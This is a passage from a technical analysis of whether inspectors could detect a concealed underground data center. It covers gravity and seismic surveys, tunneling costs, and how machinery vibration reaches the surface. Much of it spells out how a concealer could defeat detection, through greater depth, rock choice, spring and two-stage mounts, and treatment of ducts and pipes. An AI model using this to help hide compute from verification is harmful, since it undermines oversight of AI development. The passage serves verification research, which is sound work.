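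Their quantum gradiometer did much better than either gravimeter at 5 m, where it needed a cavity radius of only 1.3 m, but they judged it poor below about 20 m. At 50 m, none of the three instruments reached a 75% chance of detecting any chamber or tunnel up to 10 m in radius. The reference site has the volume of a sphere with a radius of 25 m, so the results do not rule out detecting it at 100 m. They suggest, however, that calculations based on instrument limits alone overestimate the distance at which an inspector could detect a site.

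Field tests by the treaty's preparatory organization are more encouraging. In 2023 its staff surveyed the ground above the Channel Tunnel, where two rail tunnels 7.6 m in diameter run through chalk at a depth of 90 m. *2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques* (Gaya Pique, Motschka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gravity anomalies were consistent with the tunnels' positions. Two empty tunnels of that size should lower gravity by roughly 30 microgals, so a signal of that strength is usable, at least along a line that crosses a known target. The reference hall would produce a similar signal at a depth of about 190 m, but it would be harder to find without knowing where to look.

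Like the other geophysical methods, a gravity survey is better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a wide area. *Microgravimetric Investigations for Shallow Depth Cavity Detection* (2005) describes a survey that took readings at 1,700 stations to map cavities about 15 m down in a single Budapest park. A deeper cavity affects gravity over a wider area, so the stations can be farther apart, but each reading still has to be accurate to a few microgals.

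An inspector can detect a cavity more easily if someone surveyed gravity at the site before the digging began. Subtracting the earlier survey from the later one removes the effect of the bedrock and most of the soil, which are the same in both, so the new cavity stands out much more clearly. Groundwater remains a problem, since a one-meter change in the water table in rock with 10% pore space alters gravity by about 4 microgals. The inspector might still recognize a 13-microgal change from a hall at 300 m, especially after measuring water levels in wells, but almost certainly not a 1-microgal change from one at 1,000 m. A baseline survey made after the hall was dug is useless, which gives an advantage to a concealer who digs before an agreement exists.

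### Why seismic images get coarser with depth

The detail in an active seismic image depends on the wavelength of the waves the crew sends down, which is their speed divided by their frequency. Happer and colleagues use a speed of about 5,000 m/s for solid rock, which gives wavelengths of 20 m at 250 Hz, 50 m at 100 Hz and 500 m at 10 Hz.

Rock absorbs a roughly fixed fraction of a wave's energy per wavelength, so shorter waves fade sooner. Geophysicists describe this absorption with the quality factor, or Q, which is higher in rock that absorbs less. The 1999 study used a Q of 10 to 30 for rock near the surface and concluded that 250 Hz waves remain reliable over only 200 to 600 m. That distance is about Q wavelengths, over which absorption alone reduces the wave's amplitude to about 4% of its initial value.

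An echo has to travel down and back, so by the same rule the shortest usable wavelength is twice the depth divided by Q. That is 20 to 60 m for a target at 300 m and 67 to 200 m for one at 1,000 m. At 100 m the rock would pass wavelengths of 7 to 20 m, but survey equipment that works up to 250 Hz can't produce waves shorter than 20 m. Two surfaces normally have to be about a quarter of a wavelength apart before their echoes separate. An image could therefore separate a hall's floor from its roof if the hall were at least 5 to 15 m high at a depth of 300 m, or at least 17 to 50 m high at 1,000 m. Intacture's tunnels are 7 m high, which may be too low at 300 m and is probably too low at 1,000 m.

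In the hardest rock, the inspector's chances are better than the figures for 1,000 m suggest, because unweathered granite can have a Q in the hundreds. An air-filled hall also helps the inspector because it reflects nearly all of the wave energy that hits it, and may return an echo even when it is smaller than a wavelength. But such an echo shows only that something is there, not its size or shape, and for a small target its amplitude is inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength. Natural fractures and changes of rock type also return echoes.

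### Radar and electrical methods

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground. Moist soil or clay can absorb them within a few meters, while in dry, solid rock they may reach tens of meters. Electrical surveys pass current through the ground between metal stakes. *Gravity to Cavity* (Peng, Wang and Li, 2025) lists limited depth as a weakness of both methods. *Application of Active Seismic and Electrical Methods* (Sweeney and Mellors, 2014) gives the usual reach of direct-current surveys as 100 to 200 m. Gaya Pique and colleagues describe tests in the Austrian Alps above caves 5 to 15 m across and 40 to 350 m deep, where the electrical method directly detected only some of the shallow caves. The reference site might be within reach at 100 m, but not at 300 m.

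### The gravity low over a 1985 nuclear test

A gravity low found at the site of a deep nuclear test seems to contradict all this. In June 1985 the United States exploded a device called Salut at a depth of 608 m beneath Pahute Mesa in Nevada, and the ground above did not collapse into a crater. *Integrated Geophysical Analysis at a Legacy Test Site* (Yang, Mellors and colleagues, 2015) nonetheless reports "a clear gravity low in the area of the explosion". If surveyors can detect a cavity at 600 m, a hall at 300 m might seem easy to find.

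The explosion disturbed far more rock than a data center would. *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation* (Pawloski, 2012) calculates a cavity radius of 62 m from the top of the announced yield range of 20 to 150 kilotons. That gives a volume of about a million cubic meters, 16 times the reference site's. The roof fell in about ten hours after the explosion, and the collapse rose to between 268 and 282 m below the surface, possibly higher. It left a column of broken rock more than 300 m tall and about 120 m wide.

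A million cubic meters of empty space at 608 m, in rock of 2,000 kg/m³, would reduce gravity by about 36 microgals. The collapse carried some of that space upward, which could double the effect. The real value may be lower, because an explosion pushes rock outward and compresses it, whereas tunneling removes it. The reference hall at the same depth would reduce gravity by 3 microgals.

The seismic results from the site are also less promising than they first appear. Sweeney and Mellors used a small vibrating truck of the kind that treaty inspectors would probably bring, and for safety they kept it about 250 m from the point above the explosion. Some echoes came from near the cavity, but they were not distinctive enough to identify it. A second method, which uses the speed of waves traveling along the surface, revealed a slow zone about 150 m wide, and they thought this result was good enough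 to guide drilling. In one model, waves traveled at about 820 m/s in the zone and 1,300 m/s in the surrounding rock. However, the team had set the bottom of the zone in advance, using the known depth of the explosion.

The method worked in Nevada because the column of broken rock was itself a large target. A carefully dug hall doesn't leave a similar column. Blasting usually damages the rock for no more than a few meters around the walls, and beyond that, waves travel at almost their normal speed.

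An electrical method that uses low-frequency fields from a distant transmitter reached 700 m at the same site, much deeper than direct current can reach. It failed to show the cavity because a steel pipe near the surface, 2.4 m wide and 43 m long, dominated the readings. This failure is fairly useful to an inspector because a data center also needs metal leading down to it, and a steel-lined shaft could be easier to detect than the hall at the bottom.

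### What each extra meter costs

A deeper facility needs a longer access route. The table gives typical engineering values, or calculations from them. Actual costs vary widely with the country and the rock. The table assumes a truck ramp that descends one meter in seven and has a cross-section of 25 m², and an average surface temperature of 10 °C.

| | 100 m | 300 m | 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of access ramp | 0.7 km | 2.1 km | 7.1 km |
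| Rock removed for the ramp | 18,000 m³ | 53,000 m³ | 177,000 m³ |
| Digging time at 100–150 m a month | 5–7 months | 14–21 months | 4–6 years |
| Cost at $5,000–10,000 per meter | $4–7 million | $11–21 million | $35–71 million |
| Natural rock temperature | About 13 °C | 18–19 °C | 35–40 °C |
| Warming of air on the way down | 1 °C | 3 °C | 10 °C |
| Pressure in a water pipe from the surface | 10 bar | 29 bar | 98 bar |

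At 300 m, the ramp produces nearly as much waste rock as the reference hall, and at 1,000 m almost three times as much. Vertical shafts need less digging. Two shafts 6 m across and 1,000 m deep produce 57,000 m³. Shafts also take less time than a ramp, but they cost several times more per meter and need hoists at the surface. Shafts of similar depth have been built before. Switzerland built an access shaft of about 800 m at Sedrun for the Gotthard Base Tunnel, and *Environmental Measurements in the Sedrun Access Shaft to the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2026) found no obstacle to installing a physics experiment of that height in it.

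The cheapest way to get deep cover is to tunnel horizontally into a steep mountain. Under a 30-degree slope, a level tunnel has 300 m of rock overhead after about 520 m and 1,000 m after about 1.7 km. This avoids hoists and long ramps but requires mountainous terrain.

Ventilation gets harder with depth mainly because deep air is warm. Removing all of the reference site's heat with air that warms by 15 °C would take about 330 m³/s, which would flow through a 6 m shaft at 12 m/s. Overcoming friction in one intake shaft and one exhaust shaft would take roughly 80 kW of fan power at 300 m and 260 kW at 1,000 m, which a 6 MW site could supply.

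Temperature is a bigger difficulty. Air warms by nearly 10 °C per kilometer as it descends, because the weight of the air above compresses it. Summer air that enters at 24 °C would reach a hall at 1,000 m at about 34 °C, warmer than the air that leaves Intacture today, and the rock around the hall would be hotter still. An air-cooled site would probably need chillers for much of the year. A liquid-cooled site could do without them if its coolant can run above 40 °C, but either its pipes would have to withstand almost 100 bar or heat exchangers would have to pass the heat up in stages. The site would also have to pump out any groundwater that leaked in for as long as it existed. Lifting ten liters a second from 1,000 m takes about 100 kW, before pump losses.

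A state could probably afford any of this. L'Adige described Intacture as a €50 million project, and the 4,600 or so H100s that the reference site could power would cost about $140 million at $30,000 each. Time may matter more than money. Going from 300 m to 1,000 m by ramp adds roughly three to four years of tunneling, the phase when a site is easiest to hear, even though inspectors would already struggle to detect the cavity at 300 m.

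## Depth against methods that listen for machinery

Moving the reference hall from 100 m to 1,000 m deep weakens its gravity signal a hundredfold and its gravity-gradient signal a thousandfold. The vibration from a 50 Hz machine inside it weakens only about 26-fold, or about 12-fold in sound granite. Being directly overhead also matters less for detecting vibration than for measuring gravity. If a geophone can detect a machine from 1,000 m away, burying the machine 300 m deep removes only 9% of the ground area where the geophone would work.

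### How rock weakens vibration

As vibration travels outward, its energy spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Ground speed varies with the square root of the energy, so it falls in simple proportion to distance. The rock also turns some of the energy into heat, which leaves this fraction of the amplitude:

e^(−πfR/Qc)

Here f is the frequency, R the distance, c the wave speed and Q the quality factor, which is higher in rock that absorbs less. The exponent is π times the number of wavelengths between the machine and the sensor, divided by Q. At 5,000 m/s a 50 Hz wave is 100 m long, so a hall 1,000 m deep is only ten wavelengths below the surface. The table shows how much of the amplitude remains after absorption.

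| Frequency | 100 m, Q = 30 | 300 m, Q = 30 | 1,000 m, Q = 30 | 1,000 m, Q = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz | 95% | 85% | 59% | 92% |
| 50 Hz | 90% | 73% | 35% | 85% |
| 100 Hz | 81% | 53% | 12% | 73% |
| 250 Hz | 59% | 21% | 0.5% | 46% |

A Q of 30 is the top of the range that Happer and colleagues gave for ground near the surface, and it is too low for deep, unweathered granite. Builders like granite with few cracks because a large hall in it needs little support, but the lack of cracks also makes it carry vibration well. Someone hiding a data center could choose softer or more fractured rock, but would have to pay for more bolts, concrete and pumping.

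At very low frequencies, machine vibration travels much farther than any of these depths. Marcillo and Maccarthy (2018), in *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise*, report that industrial vibration is observable at several tens of kilometers. In *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States* (2020), the same researchers counted about 1.5 million machine-like tones in a year of data from 1,732 seismic stations. The most common frequencies were between 0.9 and 5.5 Hz, and they suspected that wind and hydroelectric generators were the source. The range of tens of kilometers doesn't apply to a data center, whose main lines are mostly at 25 Hz and above. Over 30 km of rock with a Q of 200, absorption alone would cut a 50 Hz line by a factor of more than 100.

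The weathered layer just below a sensor can weaken a signal as much as the much thicker rock beneath it. For *Applying Seismic Methods to National Security Problems* (2003), Harben, Harris and colleagues fired buried charges above a tunnel complex at a mine-safety laboratory in Pennsylvania and looked for echoes from the tunnels. Their modeling showed that the echoes would be too weak to see because the weathered layer trapped and absorbed the energy. Vibration from a buried machine crosses that layer once rather than twice, but the loss can still be large. Twenty meters of soil with a wave speed of 500 m/s and a Q of 10 removes nearly half the amplitude of a 50 Hz line, as much as 600 m of rock with a Q of 30.

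An inspector can avoid most of this loss by putting the sensor on bare rock or down a borehole. A few of the Pennsylvania sensors were on bedrock and did little better, but only because the charges were in the weathered layer, whereas a data center's machines would be in the rock below it.

### How much vibration enters the rock

For one watt of vibration entering granite, a direct calculation gives a ground speed of about 2 µm/s at 100 m, close to the 2.5 µm/s from Happer and colleagues' formula. The power that machines send into the ground is less certain. Published tests of working pumps and fans report how much the ground moved nearby but not how much power entered it, so any estimate has to assume a value for that power.

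A machine that puts 1 mW into the rock at 50 Hz would move the ground above it at about 0.07 µm/s if it were 100 m deep, 0.02 µm/s at 300 m and 0.003 µm/s at 1,000 m. These estimates assume a wave speed of 5,000 m/s and a Q of 30.

The power entering the rock can also be worked out from the force the machine exerts. For a force F that rotates with the shaft, inside solid rock of density ρ, the radiated power is:

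P = (2πfF)² / (12πρ) × (1/c³ + 2/s³)

Here s is the speed of shear waves, which shake the rock sideways and travel at about 2,900 m/s in granite. Radiating 1 mW at 50 Hz takes a force of about 3,400 newtons. A rotor of about 1.7 tonnes exerts that force at the usual balancing limit of 6.3 mm/s. That weight is plausible for a large chiller or generator but much too heavy for an ordinary pump. A 200 kg rotor turning at the same speed exerts about 400 newtons and radiates only 14 µW.

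These figures assume a machine bolted directly to the rock. Spring mounts would lower them. Wear and poor alignment can raise them, because they can multiply the force several times and the power rises with the square of the force. The table gives the ground speed in µm/s for both sources.

| Power entering the rock, at 50 Hz | 100 m | 300 m | 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mW, Q = 30 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
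| 1 mW, Q = 200 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 14 µW, Q = 30 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 14 µW, Q = 200 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |

The values for 1,000 m at a Q of 30 are probably too high by about a factor of two, because most of the energy leaves as shear waves, which have shorter wavelengths, so the rock absorbs them over a shorter distance. At a Q of 200, the correction is only about 10%.

### Natural noise and long averages

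These speeds have to stand out against both natural noise and the geophone's own noise. For a one-hertz band, Happer and colleagues gave natural noise as 0.01 µm/s at a loud site and 0.0001 µm/s at a quiet one, and the geophone's noise as 0.003 µm/s. Without further processing, the 1 mW line at 1,000 m would be about as strong as the geophone's noise and about a third as strong as the natural noise at a loud site.

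The quiet end of that range is poorly established. The standard reference curves for ground noise stop at 10 Hz. Wolin and McNamara (2020) extended them in *Establishing high-frequency noise baselines to 100 Hz*, but said that finding the natural minimum would require more recordings from good permanent stations in quiet places. That minimum hardly matters with ordinary geophones, because their own noise hides anything quieter, but an inspector with better instruments could gain up to a factor of 30 at the quietest sites.

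Averaging over a long recording makes a machine easier to detect at any site if the machine runs steadily. A recording 1,000 seconds long can separate frequencies a thousandth of a hertz apart. A perfectly steady tone keeps its full strength in one of those narrow bands, which holds only a thousandth of the noise energy in a one-hertz band. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so the noise amplitude falls about thirtyfold, to roughly 0.0001 µm/s with a geophone at a quiet site and 0.0003 µm/s at a loud one.

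Some of the 90,000 such bands between 10 and 100 Hz will be high by chance, so it is reasonable to require a line to be five times stronger than the noise. The 1 mW line would pass that test at 1,000 m even at a loud site. The 14 µW line from the pump would pass at 300 m anywhere in the natural range, but at 1,000 m it would pass only at a quiet site in rock with a high Q. Extra pumps may not make detection much easier, because each motor turns at a slightly different speed and its line falls in a different band.

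Few motors are steady enough for a 1,000-second average to lower the effective noise by the full thirtyfold. An ordinary motor follows the grid frequency, which wanders by a few hundredths of a hertz, and it slows slightly as its load rises. If a 50 Hz line wanders over 0.025 Hz, a 1,000-second average spreads it over 25 frequency bands. The inspector can do better by splitting the recording into 40-second pieces and adding up their energy, which lowers the effective noise about 14-fold. If the line wanders over 0.25 Hz, the reduction is only about eightfold.

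The High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, an 85 MW research reactor whose cooling plant researchers have recorded for years, provides some data on this. Marcillo, Maceira and colleagues (2020), in *The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor*, found a tone near 21.4 Hz, with several harmonics, that appeared once the reactor reached 90% of full power. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, tracked the tone in airborne sound at eight start-ups and shutdowns over 11 months and found frequencies from 21.14 to 21.40 Hz. The readings cluster near 21.15 and 21.39 Hz, so they may reflect two fans or two settings rather than drift. But even within the upper cluster they differ by 0.02 Hz, which is 20 times the width of the narrow bands.

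Some pumps may produce hardly any lines, which is a more serious problem for the inspector. *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (Chai, Maceira and Marcillo, 2021) describes a test that used 24 temporary sensors around the same reactor's cooling tower and ran its pumps one at a time for about ten minutes each. The fans produced distinct lines, but the pumps mostly produced a broad rumble from 5 to 50 Hz, and up to 150 Hz at some sensors.

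Searching in narrow frequency bands does not help detect a rumble, because its energy is spread over many frequencies. If 1 mW were spread evenly over 5 to 50 Hz, it would add about 80% to the noise energy that a geophone recorded 300 m away at a quiet site, which is easy to notice when the machine starts or stops. At 1,000 m, it would add 2% at a quiet site and 0.2% at a loud one, both less than the effect of a change in the wind. However, the team analyzed ten-second windows, which cannot separate frequencies less than 0.1 Hz apart, so weak narrow lines could have gone unnoticed under the rumble.

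### DARPA's sensors and later field tests

DARPA, which commissioned the 1999 study, later built a listening system under a program called Passive Acoustic, Seismic and Electromagnetic Monitoring, or PASEM. In *Counter Underground Facilities*, a 2004 talk on the agency's work, Duckworth described a prototype made of a few high-performance sensor stations that crews placed by hand around a site and linked by radio. Natural and man-made clutter, rather than wind or the instruments' own noise, limited what the sensors could detect. The designers also worked on pressing geophones firmly into the soil, because a loose geophone records ground motion poorly.

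PASEM partly corrected for drifting lines. Duckworth's slides show a magnetic sensor that supplies a 60 Hz reference from the mains and a tracker that retunes the filters as a machine's frequency changes. The reference removes drift that comes from the grid. But a motor's speed relative to the mains still changes with its load, so the tracker has to find and follow the line, which is hard when the line is too weak to see without averaging.

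Duckworth said the program had proved that signals from underground facilities reveal their function and level of activity. He gave no distances, and the demonstration at two stand-in facilities had not yet taken place. DARPA was also about to fly sensors in a quiet pod towed behind an aircraft, mainly to detect electrical equipment from the fields it produces. He said the system found only active facilities, and he asked for ideas on how to tell a hospital from a hostile bunker when both were running on emergency power.

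The Oak Ridge work supports his claim about activity at short range. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that its team could predict with 98% accuracy whether the reactor was on or off from seismic and acoustic recordings. *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* (Chai, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) used data from a single station about 50 m away. In the cooling-tower tests, every sensor detected the pumps, including the farthest sensor at 120 m, and the researchers correctly located one pump from the strength of the vibration at each sensor. But these machines stood on the surface, and the reactor rejects about 14 times as much heat as the reference site would. The same fan at the same speed also produced different patterns at different sensors, so an inspector could not simply match a recording to a library of known machines.

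Tests through deep rock have mostly involved stronger sources than a data center. Rabade, Wu and colleagues recorded for a month with 17 geophones, about 200 m apart, on the surface above a working coal mine for *Isolating and Tracking Noise Sources across an Active Longwall Mine*. They separated the mining noise from the rest of the background by comparing recordings from pairs of geophones. A longwall mine is far louder than a server hall because heavy machines cut the coal and the roof collapses behind them. In 1976, Powell and Watson reported in *Seismic Detection of Trapped Miners Using In-Mine Geophones* that a system meant to detect trapped miners had a maximum range of more than 1,000 feet, about 300 m. Its sensors were inside the mine, away from most surface noise and soil.

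Tunnel boring is much easier to detect than normal operation. Happer and colleagues describe a 1 MW boring machine that moved the ground 50 m above it by several microns. Even one micron of motion at 10 Hz, a ground speed of about 60 µm/s, takes roughly 160 W of vibration by their formula, more than 100,000 times the 1 mW assumed for a large chiller or generator. A laser aimed at the ground from a distance also detected the borer, so it might be possible to listen from an aircraft. But they found such lasers at least 30 times noisier than a geophone, and 300 to 1,000 times noisier in turbulent daytime air. They judged the method marginal for ground vibration beyond a fraction of a kilometer, so an inspector listening for pumps needs sensors on the ground.

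The most relevant work on locating a quiet source is a simulation. In *Detection of Buried Machinery in Underground Tunnels Using Three-Dimensional Seismic Gradiometry*, Hoots, Jensen and colleagues (2019) modeled a small tunnel 100 m deep in granite-like rock. The source was a four-inch valve in a drainage pipe, which the weight of the water above slams shut with a force of 8,000 newtons in about 20 milliseconds. They estimated the direction of the wave from small differences between neighboring sensors. Three groups of ten sensors, each group only 8 or 9 m across, were enough to locate the valve. Real rock would be less uniform than the model, so the direction estimates would be worse.

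Depth makes the valve louder because water pressure rises with depth. Under a full 1,000 m column, the same valve would close with ten times the force. This would roughly cancel the tenfold loss from distance, leaving only absorption to hide the valve. An operator could avoid the problem by using slow-closing valves or pumping the water up in stages.

Fiber-optic sensing could make dense sensor networks cheaper. An instrument at one end of a cable sends laser pulses along it and measures how each stretch of fiber deforms, so one cable acts as thousands of sensors. Each point is less sensitive than a good seismometer, and researchers working in coal mines have run the cable underground, close to the source. The Sanford Underground Research Facility, a laboratory in a former South Dakota gold mine, has hosted a three-dimensional fiber array because it is away from the surface waves that make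 up much of the Earth's background vibration. These waves die out within about one wavelength of the surface, or about 100 m in hard rock at 25 Hz and less in soil. An inspector allowed to drill could therefore put fiber or geophones below much of the noise.

### Magnetic fields from machinery

The magnetic field of a simple source, or dipole, falls with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at 1,000 m than at 100 m. Hard rock adds little to this weakening. Happer and colleagues' rule of thumb is that absorption reduces a 50 Hz field to 37% over about 2 km of typical granite, but over only about 200 m of wet clay. They calculated that a one-amp current around a loop of one square meter produces 10⁻¹⁶ tesla at 1 km, and thought a commercial coil could detect that in about 100 seconds.

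Natural magnetic noise, much of it from distant lightning, is a tighter limit. Near 50 Hz it is typically around 10⁻¹³ tesla in a one-hertz band, a thousand times the field of that loop. With 1,000 seconds of averaging, a source would still have to be about 30 times stronger than the loop to match the noise. Measuring only the vertical field might help, because natural noise should be mostly horizontal. Interference from nearby power lines is harder to exclude because it is at the same frequency. Happer and colleagues did not know how strong the fields of real machinery were, and recommended measuring ordinary commercial equipment before taking the idea further.

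## Isolating machinery from the rock

Adding 900 m of rock above a 50 Hz machine weakens its vibration 12- to 26-fold and can take years of tunneling. A set of steel springs under the machine can weaken the vibration more than 40-fold and typically costs a few thousand dollars or less. The springs only work this well if the vibration has no other path into the rock, but it usually has several.

### How a spring mount works

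A machine on springs has a natural frequency, the rate at which it bobs when pushed down and released. The springs pass vibration much slower than this to the floor almost unchanged. When the vibration is much faster, the machine is too heavy to move far before the force reverses, so the springs hardly change length and pass little of the vibration to the floor.

Engineers describe a mount by its transmissibility, the fraction of the vibrating force that reaches the floor:

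T = √[(1 + (2ζr)²) / ((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)]

Here r is the machine's frequency divided by the mount's natural frequency, and the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly friction stops the bobbing. T is above 1 until r reaches √2, so a mount amplifies vibration slower than that. A US military manual on noise control, *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, likewise says isolation begins at a ratio of 1.4.

For a 50 Hz line on a 5 Hz mount with a damping ratio of 0.1, r is 10 and 2ζr is 2. The formula gives √(5 / 9,805), so about 2.3% of the force gets through, a roughly 44-fold reduction. Without damping, only 1% would get through, but the machine would shake violently as it passed through 5 Hz during startup. Even with damping, the mount amplifies the force about fivefold at 5 Hz. This doesn't help an inspector much, because an unbalanced rotor exerts only a hundredth as much force at 5 Hz as at 50 Hz.

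A softer mount isolates better but sags more. Steel springs compress by about 1 cm under the machine's weight for a 5 Hz mount, and would compress by 25 cm for a 1 Hz mount. A flexible floor acts as another spring, so *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090* rejects claims of 95 or 98% isolation that ignore the mass and stiffness of the floor slab. Solid rock barely bends, so the formula should be more accurate in a mine than on the upper floor of an office building.

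### What reaches the surface from a mounted machine

The table shows the earlier estimates of ground speed divided by 44, in µm/s. The 1 mW source corresponds to a 1.7-tonne rotor, such as a large chiller might have, and the 14 µW source to the 200 kg rotor of a pump.

| Power entering the rock before mounting | 100 m | 300 m | 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mW, Q = 30 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |
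| 1 mW, Q = 200 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.00015 |
| 14 µW, Q = 30 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.000007 |
| 14 µW, Q = 200 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 |

A geophone's own noise is about 0.003 µm/s in a one-hertz band. At 300 m, the larger machine's vibration is six to eight times that level without a mount and one-seventh to one-fifth of it with one. At 1,000 m, the mounted machine's vibration is one-fiftieth to one-twentieth of the geophone's noise.

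The inspector can recover some of this by averaging. For a perfectly steady tone at a quiet site, 1,000 seconds of recording lowers the detection threshold to about 0.0005 µm/s. At 300 m, the larger machine would then be just detectable in good granite but fall just below the threshold in rock with a Q of 30. If the tone's frequency wanders over 0.025 Hz, the threshold is about 0.001 µm/s, and the inspector can detect the machine at 100 m but not at 300 m.

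A good mount can therefore hide a machine from an ordinary geophone at 300 m, but it may not hide it from a better sensor at a quiet site. If natural ground motion there were the only limit, the detection threshold for the same wandering line would be about 0.00004 µm/s. The larger machine would then be detectable at 1,000 m in granite despite its mount, and borderline in poorer rock. At a naturally loud site, a better sensor would offer almost no advantage.

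### Two-stage mounts, floating floors and slow machines

In a two-stage mount, the machine stands on springs on a heavy block, which stands on more springs. At high frequencies and with little damping, doubling the vibration frequency reduces the transmitted force about 16-fold, compared with fourfold for a single stage. In the table's example, the block is as heavy as the machine, and both sets of springs sag by 1 cm and have a damping ratio of 0.1.

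| Frequency of the vibration | Force passed by a single 5 Hz mount | Force passed by a two-stage mount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 510% | 190% |
| 8 Hz | 66% | 80% |
| 12.5 Hz | 21% | 13% |
| 25 Hz | 5.9% | 0.75% |
| 50 Hz | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 Hz | 1.0% | 0.02% |

A floating floor is a concrete slab that rests on springs or rubber pads, with a gap between it and the rock. If the machines on it have their own springs, the slab serves as the heavy block for all of them. A slab 10 m square and 30 cm thick weighs about 72 tonnes, much more than the pumps it would carry. The gap has to be vented because trapped air also acts as a spring. Air trapped in a 5 cm gap would give this slab a natural frequency of 8 to 10 Hz even if the other springs were very soft.

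Cheyenne Mountain, a US military command post built inside Colorado granite in the 1960s, has 15 steel buildings standing on more than 1,000 large springs, and its pipes have flexible connectors. The springs protect the buildings from the ground shock of a nuclear attack. The same formula describes how motion passes through the springs in either direction, so springs that reduce the shock reaching the buildings also reduce the vibration reaching the rock. Cheyenne Mountain is good evidence that a state can put a whole underground facility on springs and run it for decades. It is much weaker evidence that such a facility is quiet, because its designers were preparing for sudden, violent movement and there seem to be no public measurements of the vibration it gives off.

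Slow machines are the hardest to isolate. A large fan turning at 8 Hz passes about two-thirds of its force through a mount with a natural frequency of 5 Hz. The two-stage mount in the table is worse because one of its own natural frequencies is about 9 Hz. Reducing the fan's force 44-fold would take a 0.8 Hz mount, whose steel springs would sag 39 cm under the fan's weight. Air springs, which support the machine on compressed air, can reach 1 or 2 Hz without sagging as far, but they need valves to keep them level.

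On the other hand, slow machines start out quieter. At the usual balancing limit, an 8 Hz rotor moves the ground only about a fortieth as much as a 50 Hz rotor of the same mass. If both are on 5 Hz mounts, their vibrations are about equally strong close by, but at 1,000 m in rock with a Q of 30, the slow rotor's vibration is nearly twice as strong because the rock absorbs less of it. Big fans also have heavier rotors than pumps. Once all the machinery is on mounts, the fans may therefore be what an inspector detects, although geophones work less well below 10 Hz.

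### How vibration gets around a mount

The formula covers only the force that travels through the springs. If pipes and ducts carry another 5% of a machine's force to the rock, the total rises from the mount's 2.3% to 7.3%, which is only about a 14-fold reduction. Even a perfect mount could not achieve more than a 20-fold reduction. The concealer has to deal with these other paths before a two-stage mount is worth buying.

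Gravitational-wave observatories provide some of the best measurements of these paths. They detect ripples in space by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors, and vibration from their own fans and pumps can spoil the data. *Reducing the Virgo site infrastructure noise* (Fiori, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to quieten the ventilation at Virgo, an observatory on the surface near Pisa. The fan and motor of one air-handling unit already stood on soft springs. The team added springs with a cutoff near 3 Hz under the whole casing and found no noticeable change in the mirror hall next door.

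They then freed a duct that was touching a partition wall, which made no difference in the hall either. They finally found the main path by disconnecting the ducts and covering the open ends. Plastic foil left the noise in the hall unchanged, but wooden boards reduced it considerably, so most of the noise was traveling through the air in the ducts. Fitting a fan with a quieter blade shape reduced the sound between 10 and 50 Hz by about 10 decibels, or threefold in pressure. The vibration of the hall floor also halved between 7 and 70 Hz, with the same springs in place.

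Airborne sound could matter in a data center too. Sound at 85 decibels, a typical level in a hall full of server fans, exerts a pressure of about 0.36 pascals on the walls. If that pressure acted in step across 200 m² of wall, the force would be about 70 newtons, roughly what the 1.7-tonne rotor transmits through its 5 Hz mount. The real force would be lower because a 50 Hz sound wave is only 7 m long, so its pressures on different parts of the wall partly cancel, though less so at lower frequencies.

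A pump transmits vibration through its pipes and through pressure pulses in the water inside them. Fiori and colleagues mounted pumps and hung pipes on springs and fitted rubber joints, which significantly reduced the vibration of the hall floor. When the team slowed one pump by about 10%, the pressure pulses and the floor vibration between 30 and 40 Hz both weakened. Closing a valve on some unused pipes reduced the vibration between 65 and 80 Hz. They also report that maintenance cut some pumps' vibration at the rotation frequency by up to a factor of three, so a hidden site would have to keep its machines in good repair to stay quiet.

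Noise from groundwater is harder to deal with because it doesn't come from a machine. *Construction of KAGRA* (2017) reports more seismic noise near a drain pipe in the tunnels of KAGRA, an underground observatory in Japan. A data center in wet rock would need similar drains.

Cable trays can carry vibration, as pipes can, if they are rigidly attached to both the machine and the wall. Slack in the cables mostly solves this, but it does not affect the current inside them. At Virgo, one fan's turning drive belt produced small spectral lines in the mains current 2.24 Hz above and below 50 Hz. An inspector with a sensor on the supply line might learn that a fan was running without detecting any vibration.

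Pipes and ducts that reach the surface are also useful to an inspector, because vibration in them doesn't have to cross the rock. Happer and colleagues expected vents, transformers and exposed water pipes to vibrate at around 1 µm/s, about 50 times the ground motion 300 m above the larger machine without a mount. Contractors had already used a laser to measure vibration from a distance on the exhaust stack of underground generators, but Happer and colleagues added that a well-hidden facility may not have an exposed stack.

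### How quiet machinery is in hard rock

Measurements from KAGRA are the closest available to those an inspector would want. It lies at least 200 m deep in hard rock, and its pumps, compressors, ventilation and cooling equipment resemble a data center's. For *The KAGRA underground environment and lessons for the Einstein Telescope* (2021), Badaracco, De Rossi and colleagues moved a seismometer along its tunnels in late 2019. A clean-room compressor near the central station produced strong noise between 20 and 100 Hz, but they found no clear sign of it 35 m farther on.

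Seismic waves don't fade that fast, so the team suspected that sound from the compressor was shaking the nearby rock surface, or the seismometer itself, and that very little energy was entering the rock as waves. They contrasted this with Virgo and its American counterpart LIGO, where vibration from machinery travels through the ground and can dominate the recordings.

The formula for radiated power explains at least part of the difference. For the same force and frequency, the power entering the ground is inversely proportional to the ground's density and to the cube of its shear-wave speed. Soft soil with a shear-wave speed of 250 m/s receives about 2,000 times as much power as granite. The ground speeds estimated above already assume granite, so the concealer gains no further reduction.

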